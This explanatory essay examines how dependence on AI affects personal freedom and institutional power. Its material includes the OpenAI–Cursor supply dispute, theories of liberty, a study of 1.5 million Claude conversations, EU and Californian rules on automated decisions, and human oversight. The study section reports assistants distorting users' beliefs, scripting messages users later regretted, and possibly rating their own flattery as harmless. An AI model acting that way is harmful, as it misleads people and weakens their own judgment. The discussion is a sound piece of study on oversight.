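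Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic. Truell had reason to play down the loss, but Cursor had alternatives. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models in Cursor.

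Individual programmers could have kept some access by connecting their own OpenAI accounts and paying for what they used, but according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), this would not have worked with Cursor's autocomplete or background agents.

OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the deadline arrived instead of carrying out its threat, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would get the whole GPT-6 family of models, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced. In return, Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports, OpenAI got stronger protections over how its models and their outputs could be used. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, and outsiders cannot tell how much SpaceX conceded.

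Mutual dependence may explain the outcome. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses by the news site TechCrunch. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue from a popular programming tool before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX may have wanted to protect a product it had just bought for $60 billion. SpaceX may also hope to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

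Cursor was in an unusually strong position because it had several other suppliers and one of the world's richest owners. A small firm that had built its product around one company's model would have had far less bargaining power. The programmers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor had no part in either decision, although OpenAI acknowledged that they were the most affected. They could switch suppliers, but mostly to another of the few companies that make leading models.

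When many organisations buy from the same few companies, the people they deal with may have fewer alternatives than it seems. Suppose ten banks use the same program to judge loan applications. An applicant refused by one bank will probably be refused by the other nine, so in practice she has one source of credit instead of ten. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few companies and models could in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. This could give more power to small groups, or move it away from people altogether. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, includes a hypothetical example in which people delegate more and more to tools from the same two companies, whose owners gain influence as a result.

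### Governments and firms that use the machines

The bank that uses the program also has power over the applicant, as a government office does over the people who need its benefits. In Robodebt, the Australian government held that power, not the program. The program let the government send hundreds of thousands of demands for repayment that officials could never have prepared by hand, and the people who received them could not choose to deal with a different government.

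An institution that gains power over the public in this way can also lose some of its power to a supplier. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, argues that governments that buy advanced AI also take on its developer's values. Developers train their models to follow rules about what to refuse and how to handle disputed questions. If a ministry uses such a model to advise people on abortion law or immigration, the developer's rules shape what citizens hear from their own government, even though no elected official chose them.

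How much power a government loses depends on its alternatives. A large state can demand changes, pay for its own model, buy from several developers, or pass laws that developers have to obey. A small country whose offices all run on one foreign company's model has less bargaining power. In either case, officials have to know the developer's rules before they can object to them.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also expect citizens to lose leverage as AI replaces their work, their thinking and their part in public life. In Emerson's terms, the state would depend less on its citizens. They point out that this can begin before AI takes over all human work, and that organised and wealthy groups had more influence than others before AI arrived. They also accept that cheaper ways to communicate and coordinate could make new kinds of democratic institution possible. If AI makes it easier for scattered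 people to act together, it could help them bargain as a group, as Emerson's weaker parties do.

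## What dependence does to personal freedom

A woman who owns a small bakery follows an AI assistant's advice on most of the decisions that matter to her. She asks it which orders to accept, whom to hire, whether a symptom needs a doctor, and where to put her savings. The advice has been good, and she can cancel her subscription whenever she likes. Three well-known accounts of freedom lead to different answers about whether she has lost any.

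### Interference, autonomy and domination

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin called people free in the "negative" sense to the extent that nobody interferes with what they could otherwise do. He later compared this freedom to the number of doors open to a person, whether or not she wants to go through them. By that measure the baker has lost no freedom. Nobody forbids her to hire someone else or to leave her savings in the bank, and the assistant helped her find a grant she had never heard of.

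Berlin rejected the idea that freedom means getting what one wants, because people could then become free simply by giving up the desires they cannot satisfy. In his sense, the baker is free because she could act differently, whether or not she is satisfied with the assistant. He also distinguished being unfree from being unable, since nobody is oppressed by being unable to jump ten feet into the air. Likewise, if the baker forgets how to price a wedding cake, she has lost an ability without anyone taking a freedom from her.

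Dependence is more worrying if freedom means autonomy, the capacity to set one's own goals and act on them. The baker opened her shop to make bread she was proud of. In her first month she asked the assistant to help her earn more, and she never withdrew the request. It recommended supplying rolls to a café, then taking a supermarket contract, then buying a machine that shapes dough, and each step was sensible. After four years she runs a small frozen-roll factory and can't remember deciding to.

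The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and then accept them or try to change them. If the baker looks back at how she got here and prefers the higher income, she has changed her mind, as people often do, but if she is dismayed, she has lost some control over her life. Her case is harder to judge if she no longer reflects on anything without asking the assistant, because her approval may then be something the assistant suggested.

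Berlin distrusted "positive" liberty, the idea of freedom as self-mastery, because someone who claims to know what a person's real self wants can bully her in its name and call the result liberation. A friend who insists that the baker must really want to make sourdough comes close to doing this. A company would do it if its assistant inferred the baker's "true values" from her messages and acted on them over her objections.

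Philip Pettit's account of freedom concerns what other people could do to the baker. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* quotes his 1997 definition, under which one agent dominates another by having "a power of interference on an arbitrary basis". The power is arbitrary if its holder can use it at will, without answering to the people affected or considering their interests. Freedom as non-domination means not being subject to such power, whether or not anyone uses it. Pettit's standard example is a slave who may go where he likes, but only because his kind master lets him. The company behind the assistant has never favoured lenders who pay it a commission, but it could start to, and the baker would probably not notice. In Pettit's view, that power makes her less free.

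Berlin denied that people become free by giving up their desire to go through closed doors. In 2011 Pettit used the same reasoning against him, arguing that people don't become free by flattering a doorkeeper into leaving the doors open either. Berlin's defenders can answer that a door is open today even if the doorkeeper may close it tomorrow. Berlin accepted that an easygoing despot might leave his subjects a great deal of negative liberty.

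Small changes to the baker's situation show how far the accounts differ:

| Situation | Berlin's negative liberty | Autonomy | Pettit's non-domination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A program that nobody else can alter gradually changes what she aims for | No loss | Loss | No loss |
| She sets every goal herself, but a company could secretly change the advice | No loss | No loss | Loss |
| A food-safety law that she can contest bans one of her ingredients | Loss | No loss | No loss |

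Berlin thought that every law restricts liberty, though often for good reasons. Pettit thinks a law need not make people less free if they can contest what the government does. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 145* quotes this condition from his 1997 book.

Pettit's critics think he finds unfreedom in too many places. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, which tries to answer this objection, cites Gerald Gaus's complaint that the theory turns barely felt constraints into sources of unfreedom. For instance, the maker of a weather app could lie to the baker about tomorrow's rain, but it would be absurd to say that she lives under the maker's power. Emerson's rule that power depends on need and alternatives suggests how to tell such cases from real unfreedom. The baker can replace the weather app in a minute, but a company that handles her orders, accounts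 and medical questions could do serious damage before she managed to leave it.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, objects that Pettit's ideal is self-contradictory. Citizens can be free from domination by their government only if together they are strong enough to resist it, but then they are also strong enough to dominate any individual citizen. Giving the assistant's users control of the company would create the same problem, since a majority could change the advice to a minority's disadvantage. If Simpson is right, institutions can reduce domination or shift it, but cannot eliminate it.

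*Digital Domination* (2025) applies this tradition to algorithms that influence how people think and behave, and argues that people are unfree because they have so little power over those algorithms or the companies behind them. But influence alone doesn't seem enough to make someone unfree. The baker's sister also influences her, and the baker can recognize the advice as advice and ignore it. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, so the stronger complaint against the company is that it could manipulate the baker without her finding out.

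### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The baker chose her assistant, but she had no say in the program that her tax office uses to select businesses for an audit. The state can force her to comply with its decisions, so it needs a right to make them, which philosophers call legitimacy. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argued that governments could lose some of that right by relying on algorithms, even if the results are good. He used "algocracy" for a system of government in which computer algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do within the system. His argument has three steps:

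1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. The more a government relies on algocratic systems, the less people can do either.
3. Reliance on these systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher believes that legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. Someone who cared only about results might approve of cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, and someone who cared only about procedures might accept a disastrous decision because everyone had been heard. Good results therefore count in favour of the tax office's program, but they cannot make up for every flaw in its procedures.

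Danaher illustrates the loss of understanding with Amazon's warehouses. An algorithm puts each new item wherever there is space, so unrelated products sit side by side, and workers need the algorithm to find anything. They know the system saves space and may well approve of it, but none of them could run the warehouse from memory. Danaher expects governments to adopt such systems one at a time, for good reasons, until nobody can follow how the systems together reach decisions.

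Danaher argues that if the state treats citizens as moral equals, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a decision, though not every detail of the program. The baker would therefore need to know more than that the program picks out likely tax evaders. Robodebt supports his argument. To show what was wrong, the student needed to know that the program had divided her annual earnings by 26, not just that it was meant to find overpaid benefits.

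The argument's first step is still very demanding. Few citizens can follow a central bank's reasons for raising interest rates, but many accept its right to raise them because an elected parliament gave it the task and can take it back. Danaher admits that people already rely on experts in this way, but he regards it as a compromise that societies should overcome if they can. If he is right, most modern governments already lack some legitimacy, and algorithms make the problem worse.

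It is also unclear whether the trouble comes from the machines or from the people who design them. Danaher answers that even the designers may not understand some systems, and that rule by a small group of programmers would be objectionable anyway.

He does not recommend dismantling the systems. They could help understaffed tax offices find evasion that pays for nobody's schools or hospitals, and they may be fairer than officials. Danaher cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argued that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious prejudice, and who suspected that some privileged people dislike it for that reason. Danaher does not fully endorse this, because programmers can build their own prejudices into a system. But he thinks the possible gains are large enough to look for ways of keeping the systems and giving people a real part in decisions. He examines four:

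- **Human review.** European law already gave people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by machine. But a reviewer cannot assess a program that nobody can interpret. If the law allowed only programs that experts can interpret, ordinary citizens would have to trust the experts.
- **Drugs or implants that improve thinking.** These might bring more people up to the level of the best human minds, but that would still be too low to follow a system that compares billions of records.
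- **Watching the authorities.** Citizens could record officials with their own cameras and devices. They would collect more evidence but would not understand the algorithms any better.
- **A personal AI partner.** Individuals lack the huge datasets that companies and governments hold, and they would depend on whoever built their partner. They might also just defer to it. Danaher notes that top chess players were sometimes poor partners for a computer because they second-guessed it too often.

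He also considers people merging with machines, but finds this speculative and doubts that the individual whose freedom is at stake would survive it. He thinks the best hope is to combine review with enhancement. The law would limit governments to systems that the most capable people can understand, and enhancement would bring everyone else up to that level. He doubts that the technology will arrive in time.

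Personal AI partners have become cheap since Danaher wrote. The baker can paste an audit notice into her assistant and get a plain explanation within a minute. She would once have had to pay an accountant for this. The explanation helps her a good deal if the notice contains the real reasons. If the tax office keeps them secret or does not know them, her assistant can only guess, and she may not be able to tell that it is guessing.

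### What 1.5 million conversations show

The baker's gradual move from good bread to frozen rolls is invented, and only records of how people use AI can show how often anything like it happens. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for signs of it in 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

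Under one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might wrongly convince him that the forest is worthless scrub. It might press him to rank economic needs above nature, against his own values. Or he might submit a public comment that the AI wrote for him and that misstates his view.

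Under this definition, deference is harmless unless it has one of these effects. Losing a skill is also harmless if the person doesn't need it to see the world accurately and act on her values, as when someone who has satellite navigation forgets how to steer by the stars. The number of options a person has doesn't matter, so even a prisoner can be situationally empowered if he understands his position and acts on his own values. The study therefore concerns autonomy and would not detect interference or domination. For example, a company could have complete power over the baker even if none of her conversations looked suspicious.

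People's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated that potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, moderate meant that a user regularly handed over significant but isolated decisions, and severe meant that the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. Opus also checked for signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret.

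| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Conversations grouped as moderate or severe | Signs of actual harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 7,200 | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | 0.01 to 0.1% | 7,883 | None found |
| Actions | 0.01 to 0.1% | 13,172 | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs and less often for value judgments and actions. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 0.5 percent of conversations for beliefs and 0.9 percent for actions, if the groups in the third column include every such conversation in the sample. Rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those on health, and less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about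 40 percent of all conversations.

Users had usually asked for what Claude gave them. Some had Claude write their messages to a romantic interest word for word, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it, using phrases such as "It wasn't me."

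Sharma and colleagues also looked for changes over time. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the rise took several months. Risky subjects became more common, and the share within those subjects also rose.

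The researchers do not attribute the rise to any one cause. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have begun to rate it. Better models could even have produced part of the rise, because if fewer users complain about plain mistakes, conversations about personal trouble will make up a larger share of rated conversations.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. People who have been misled usually don't know it, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that an assistant has not impaired their judgment.

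The exact rates are uncertain. In a validation test, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation that was not severe. Small errors can also greatly inflate the measured rate of something rare. If Opus wrongly rated 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severely distorting beliefs, about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent would be false alarms. Other errors make the figures too low. The screening step missed slightly more than a tenth of relevant conversations in testing, and people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

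The study also used Claude to rate Claude's answers. A model that does not classify flattery as a problem is more likely to give a flattering answer and then to rate it as harmless. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because Anthropic holds the conversations, but the researchers published their instructions so that others could try them on different assistants. Anthropic published a result unfavorable to itself, which is some reason to take the study seriously.

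The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not have detected the change in the baker's goals, which was visible only across four years of her requests for business advice. Each request would have looked sensible on its own.

### How strong the wider evidence is

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews research on the subject for policymakers. It drew on more than 100 experts and had advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report divides autonomy into authenticity (having one's own values and motives) and agency (being able to act on one's choices). Both require competence, such as the ability to understand a situation and plan.

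Much of their evidence concerns competence, including the Polish colonoscopy study and experiments on automation bias. They also cite a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. However, the participants assessed themselves, and the correlation may exist because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. There is less evidence on authenticity. In one experiment, people wrote with a chatbot that favoured one side of an argument, and both their texts and their opinions moved towards that side.

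Some people also become emotionally dependent. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened attachment to it, which would be about a million people if it had 700 million weekly users. Some studies link heavy use of AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional relationships, to loneliness, while others find that companions relieve loneliness or make no measurable difference.

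Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI can affect autonomy in several ways, but that there are "major evidence gaps". Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in this setting, little access to real conversations and few studies that follow people over time. The report calls it "highly speculative" that many individual losses could add up to harm for society. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI distorts some people's judgment in some situations, but it does not show the general decline in autonomy that the broad argument about dependence predicts.

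### How dependence can free people

Before the baker had an AI assistant, she depended on people. Her bank manager could refuse her a loan because he disliked her, and she could not afford a second accountant to check the first. Sharma and colleagues use a doctor as an example of someone who could disempower others, since doctors control access to medicines and shape what patients believe about their health. A patient who can ask a machine about her test results depends less on one doctor's explanation.

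The same is true of people whose bosses or relatives have power over them. An employee with a bullying manager can more easily start her own business if AI does the bookkeeping and drafts the contracts. A woman whose husband controls all their money can privately ask an AI what a pension is worth. In Pettit's terms, each gains freedom because her manager or husband loses the power to interfere with her at will.

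Disabled people are among those with the most to gain from depending on machines. The app Be My Eyes, which connects blind people with sighted volunteers, added AI descriptions of photographs in 2023, so a blind man can find out what a letter says without showing it to anyone he knows. Berlin would call this a new ability rather than a new freedom, since blindness is not interference by other people. But the man can now carry out more of his own plans, and the relative who used to read his post to him can no longer decide what he hears. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man whose illness had made his speech almost unintelligible could talk through a computer that decoded signals from his brain, with about 97 percent of the words correct. He depends heavily on that machine, but it has not made him less free.

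Leaving decisions to a machine can be an exercise of autonomy, because nobody has time to decide everything. If an AI assistant saves a baker six hours of paperwork a week, she can spend them at the oven. If she doesn't care which pension fund she is in, she gives up nothing important by letting a program choose it. Raz argued that people have reason to make some choices themselves even if they choose less well, but those choices differ from person to person. Illness can also limit autonomy, and Bengio and colleagues report that chatbots designed for mental health care, which are available at any hour, can bring small to moderate improvements in managing depression.

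These gains are uneven. The baker keeps the hours she saves because she owns the bakery, whereas an employer can fill an employee's spare hours with more work. The bank may replace its manager with a program that also refuses her without giving a reason. And if millions of people rely on the same company instead of their local bosses and experts, they exchange many small powers over them for one very large one. Some would be right to prefer this, since the bank manager personally disliked the baker, while a distant company has no reason to single her out. But she could find another bank manager more easily than another company of that kind, and a policy change at the company would affect all its users at once.

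### When people can no longer withdraw

In a later restatement of his theory, Pettit holds that a hindrance reduces a person's freedom only if it is not subject to her own will. He has illustrated this with a man who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard, telling him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over tonight, he interferes with the man but does not dominate him, because the man made the arrangement and can end it tomorrow.

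The baker's dependence is similar as long as she can cancel, take her records with her and have an accountant do the work next month. She chose it for her own purposes, and if she still sets them, there is little reason on any of the three accounts to call it a loss of freedom.

Freely choosing to depend on a machine does not guarantee that a person stays free once she can no longer stop. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his liberty to give up all later use of it. But people also make permanent choices that leave them free, such as having a child or giving a kidney to a brother. A person with type 1 diabetes never chose to depend on insulin and will always need it, but that need alone does not put her in anyone's power. She is in a seller's power if that seller is the only one and can charge whatever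 it likes.

Being unable to withdraw matters in the same way for the baker, because it gives the company leverage over her. Suppose the company raises her subscription from £50 to £500 a month. In her first year she could move to a rival over a weekend, so she would leave. By her sixth year she has the same legal right to cancel, but her recipes, staff rotas and supplier terms are all in the assistant, and nobody in the bakery remembers how to set a price. If leaving would cost her £20,000 in lost trade, she would need almost four years of saved fees to recover it, so she would probably stay and pay the higher price.

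Dependence can also harm people when no one is trying to exploit it. The American company Second Sight sold retinal implants that gave more than 350 blind people a crude form of vision. It ran short of money, nearly closed in 2020 and stopped supporting the implants. Patients whose implants broke had little hope of a repair and were left with a broken device in their eye.

To stop relying on the assistant, the baker also has to consider whether she should. Even if she has savings and could switch to a rival service, she may ask the assistant, as she does with most questions. A company that makes money from her subscription then controls the advice she gets about whether to leave.

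Other people's choices may also prevent her from giving up her assistant. Suppose flour wholesalers begin to take orders only from AI agents, and her bank accepts only accounts that an assistant has prepared. She could not go back to pen and paper even if she had kept her skills. She never agreed to this, and the wholesalers and the bank wanted only to save money. Berlin allowed that the arrangements people make can reduce someone else's liberty unintentionally, so he could count this as a loss of liberty. Pettit could too, if the company that runs her assistant can now dictate terms to her. If she would rather run her bakery without a machine, she has also lost some autonomy.

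## Ways to keep the ability to refuse, and how well they work

If the baker's bank accepts accounts only from AI assistants, she can refuse to use one only by giving up her bank account. A law could oblige the bank to accept paper as well, but that would help her only if somebody in the bakery could still do the bookkeeping. To refuse a machine, people need both permission and a practical alternative, and most remedies supply only one of the two. Each also targets a different step of the numbered argument about dependence:

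| Remedy | Step it could break | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal right to contest a machine's decision | People must accept the decisions | Slower decisions and more paperwork |
| Human review | People who accept decisions do not control them | Reviewers' wages, and good outputs they wrongly reject |
| Practice without the machine | People lose the skill | Staff time, and sometimes worse results |
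| Switch-off drills and second suppliers | Stopping costs more than anyone will pay | Disruption and duplicate contracts |
| Decisions reserved for people | People delegate ever more decisions | Better decisions forgone |

### Rights against automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 bars organisations from deciding solely by automated means whether, for example, to give someone a loan. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene, and can contest the result.

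In December 2023, the European Court of Justice made it harder for companies to get around the word "solely" by putting an employee's name on every decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached it.

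Earlier that year, a Dutch appeal court had considered Uber's removal of drivers from its app for suspected fraud. Uber maintained that employees had reviewed the cases, but the judges found that the employees' part in some of these decisions was little more than symbolic.

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances too weak. In February 2025 the European Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used the data to reach that result, and that a copy of the formula would not be enough. Dun & Bradstreet could, for instance, explain how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator,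 which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

Companies can give this kind of explanation even for a model that nobody can interpret, by changing one entry, such as income, and running the model again. Such an explanation would have helped the student in the Robodebt example spot the averaging. But an applicant learns only what would have changed the decision, not whether it was right. In the Austrian case the explanation also came late, after almost three years in the European court alone, and few people will go to court over €10 a month.

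These rights may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi noted that the member governments' first compromise text appeared to drop the change. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*). They can start talks with the European Parliament only after Parliament has agreed its own (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Article 22 stays as it is until the governments and Parliament agree on a new text.

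California's rule on dismissals is narrower but more specific. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to the text of the law in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). An employer who relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. If someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules, a protection that the sub-postmasters in the Horizon scandal did not have.

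However, the law leaves employers considerable room. A reviewer may corroborate the system's output with the same data the system used. For the warehouse worker who stopped to help a colleague, the scanning record will confirm that she scanned too little, and a reviewer will learn why only by asking her. The penalty is $500 per violation, which a large employer could easily afford. Legislators also removed a clause that would have let workers sue under the law, so workers depend on the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to act.

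Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 because it would have required notices about "even the most innocuous tools", according to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice*. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors. Under the law he later signed, a delivery driver who works as a contractor has no protection from dismissal by software.

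### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The makers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, and the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

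These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. EU governments adopted the amendment on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Because of the delay, nobody can say yet whether Article 14 works.

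Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that such rules can work by themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies that call for human oversight with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also thought the policies do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can buy a bad program, appoint someone to check it, and blame that person when the program fails.

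Before an agency adopts a system, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way the agency proposes. The public could then review and reject the plan. This would delay good systems as well as bad ones, but it might have stopped Robodebt.

In an experiment published in 2025, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how people oversee a program's recommendations. They asked 1,400 banking and human resources professionals from Italy and Germany to make lending or hiring decisions with a program's advice. Some used a program that discriminated by gender, and others used one designed to be fair. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. In later interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness,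 and their answers showed that they needed guidance on when to override the program.

The experiment used invented job and loan applicants, but real reviewers face the same difficulty, because discrimination is hard to see one case at a time. Suppose a program rejects 40 percent of women and 30 percent of equally qualified men. Each woman's rejection may look unremarkable to the person reviewing her file, but an auditor who compares a thousand files can see the difference. A statistical audit is therefore much better at detecting this kind of discrimination than having a person review every decision.

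Reviewers did much better at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate, with the help of a program that scores each child's risk. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied four years of the hotline's decisions and found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated would have been 20 percent if staff had followed the scores alone, but their decisions reduced it to 9 percent.

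The hotline staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so a wrong score could clash with what they knew. Someone who sees only the score and the data behind it has little to check the score against. The staff also did this work every day, which gave them the skill to notice when a score made no sense.

Reviewers also need time, which is expensive. If each of the 2,000 benefit decisions that one official signs in a day needed five minutes, her office would need about 21 people instead of one. If it can afford only her, she can properly review 96 decisions a day. She could spend half of that time on a random sample, to measure how often the program is wrong, and the other half on cases where a claimant objects. Many mistakes would still get through, but her office would know roughly how many, which it can't learn if she rushes through all 2,000.

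A reviewer with enough time, information and skill may still defer to the machine if overriding it puts her at risk, as it does a doctor who fears a lawsuit. An employer can reduce that risk by asking her for a written reason both when she accepts the output and when she overrides it, at least in a sample of cases. It could then judge her by whether the reason was sound when she gave it instead of by what happened later. This also takes time, and a jury doesn't have to judge a doctor by her employer's standard.

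Even good reviewers lose concentration if the machine is almost always right. To counter this, airports use software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags, then immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A hospital could likewise plant known errors among a program's readings, as long as it removed them before they affected a patient. It would then know what share of errors its doctors catch, which it cannot learn from the override rates that RAND's researchers want to track.

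### Practice, drills and second suppliers

Legal rights and human review both rely on people who could do better than the machine at least some of the time. Aviation has the longest experience of keeping such people in practice. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013, the American aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions.

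Some evidence suggests that regular practice helps. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots land by hand in a simulator. Recent flying predicted the pilots' performance better than total experience did. The researchers could not assign pilots to more or less practice, so other differences between short-haul and long-haul pilots may explain part of the result. Practice adds little risk on a calm day, with a second pilot watching and the autopilot ready to take over.

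But flying by hand in good weather may not prepare pilots for a failure like the one over the Atlantic. The pilots in the 2014 Boeing 747 simulator study had more trouble recognising failed instruments than handling the controls. Pilots would need to practise working out what has gone wrong, which airlines can safely arrange only in a simulator. Other professions have the same problem. A doctor who reads a few easy X-rays each week may get no better at spotting the unusual ones on which the program fails.

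An organisation can have skilled staff and still be unable to switch a machine off, because the paper forms have disappeared or another system needs the machine's output. It can check for such problems by switching the machine off on purpose. Netflix has for years run a program that randomly shuts down some of its own servers during working hours, so its engineers have to build a service that survives such failures. A hospital could turn off its scan-reading program in one department for one morning a month, with extra staff present. Such a drill is useful only if it is hard enough to fail, so managers who choose a quiet morning and announce it weeks ahead will learn little about how the department would cope in worse conditions.

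In March 2019, criminals locked the computers of the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro and demanded a ransom. The company refused to pay. Its staff ran production lines by hand and worked from paper, and at some plants retired employees came back to show them how. The attack still cost the company tens of millions of dollars, but being able to work by hand allowed it to refuse. In ten years, there may be no retired employees left who know how to do this.

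Outsiders seldom know whether a company has a fallback of this kind. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 62 percent of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies do not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. A law could require companies that run essential services to publish the results of their switch-off drills. Saeri and colleagues cite a precedent from climate policy. When Britain made listed companies report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to similar European firms. But drill results would be harder to compare than emissions, and a company might publish a plan it could never carry out.

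A second supplier protects a customer from a company that raises its prices or withdraws its product, as Cursor's other suppliers did when OpenAI threatened to cut it off. This works best if the customer already sends the second supplier some of its work, since an unused contract may fail when it is needed. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes switching easier by letting cloud customers leave at two months' notice with their data and by banning switching fees from January 2027. That would help a bakery whose recipes and staff rotas are all in one company's system, but it would not create more companies able to build leading AI models. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of catastrophic harm from concentrated power by 2030 above 10 percent even in a scenario with pragmatic safeguards, though this is their opinion,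 not a measured frequency.

### What practice costs in accuracy

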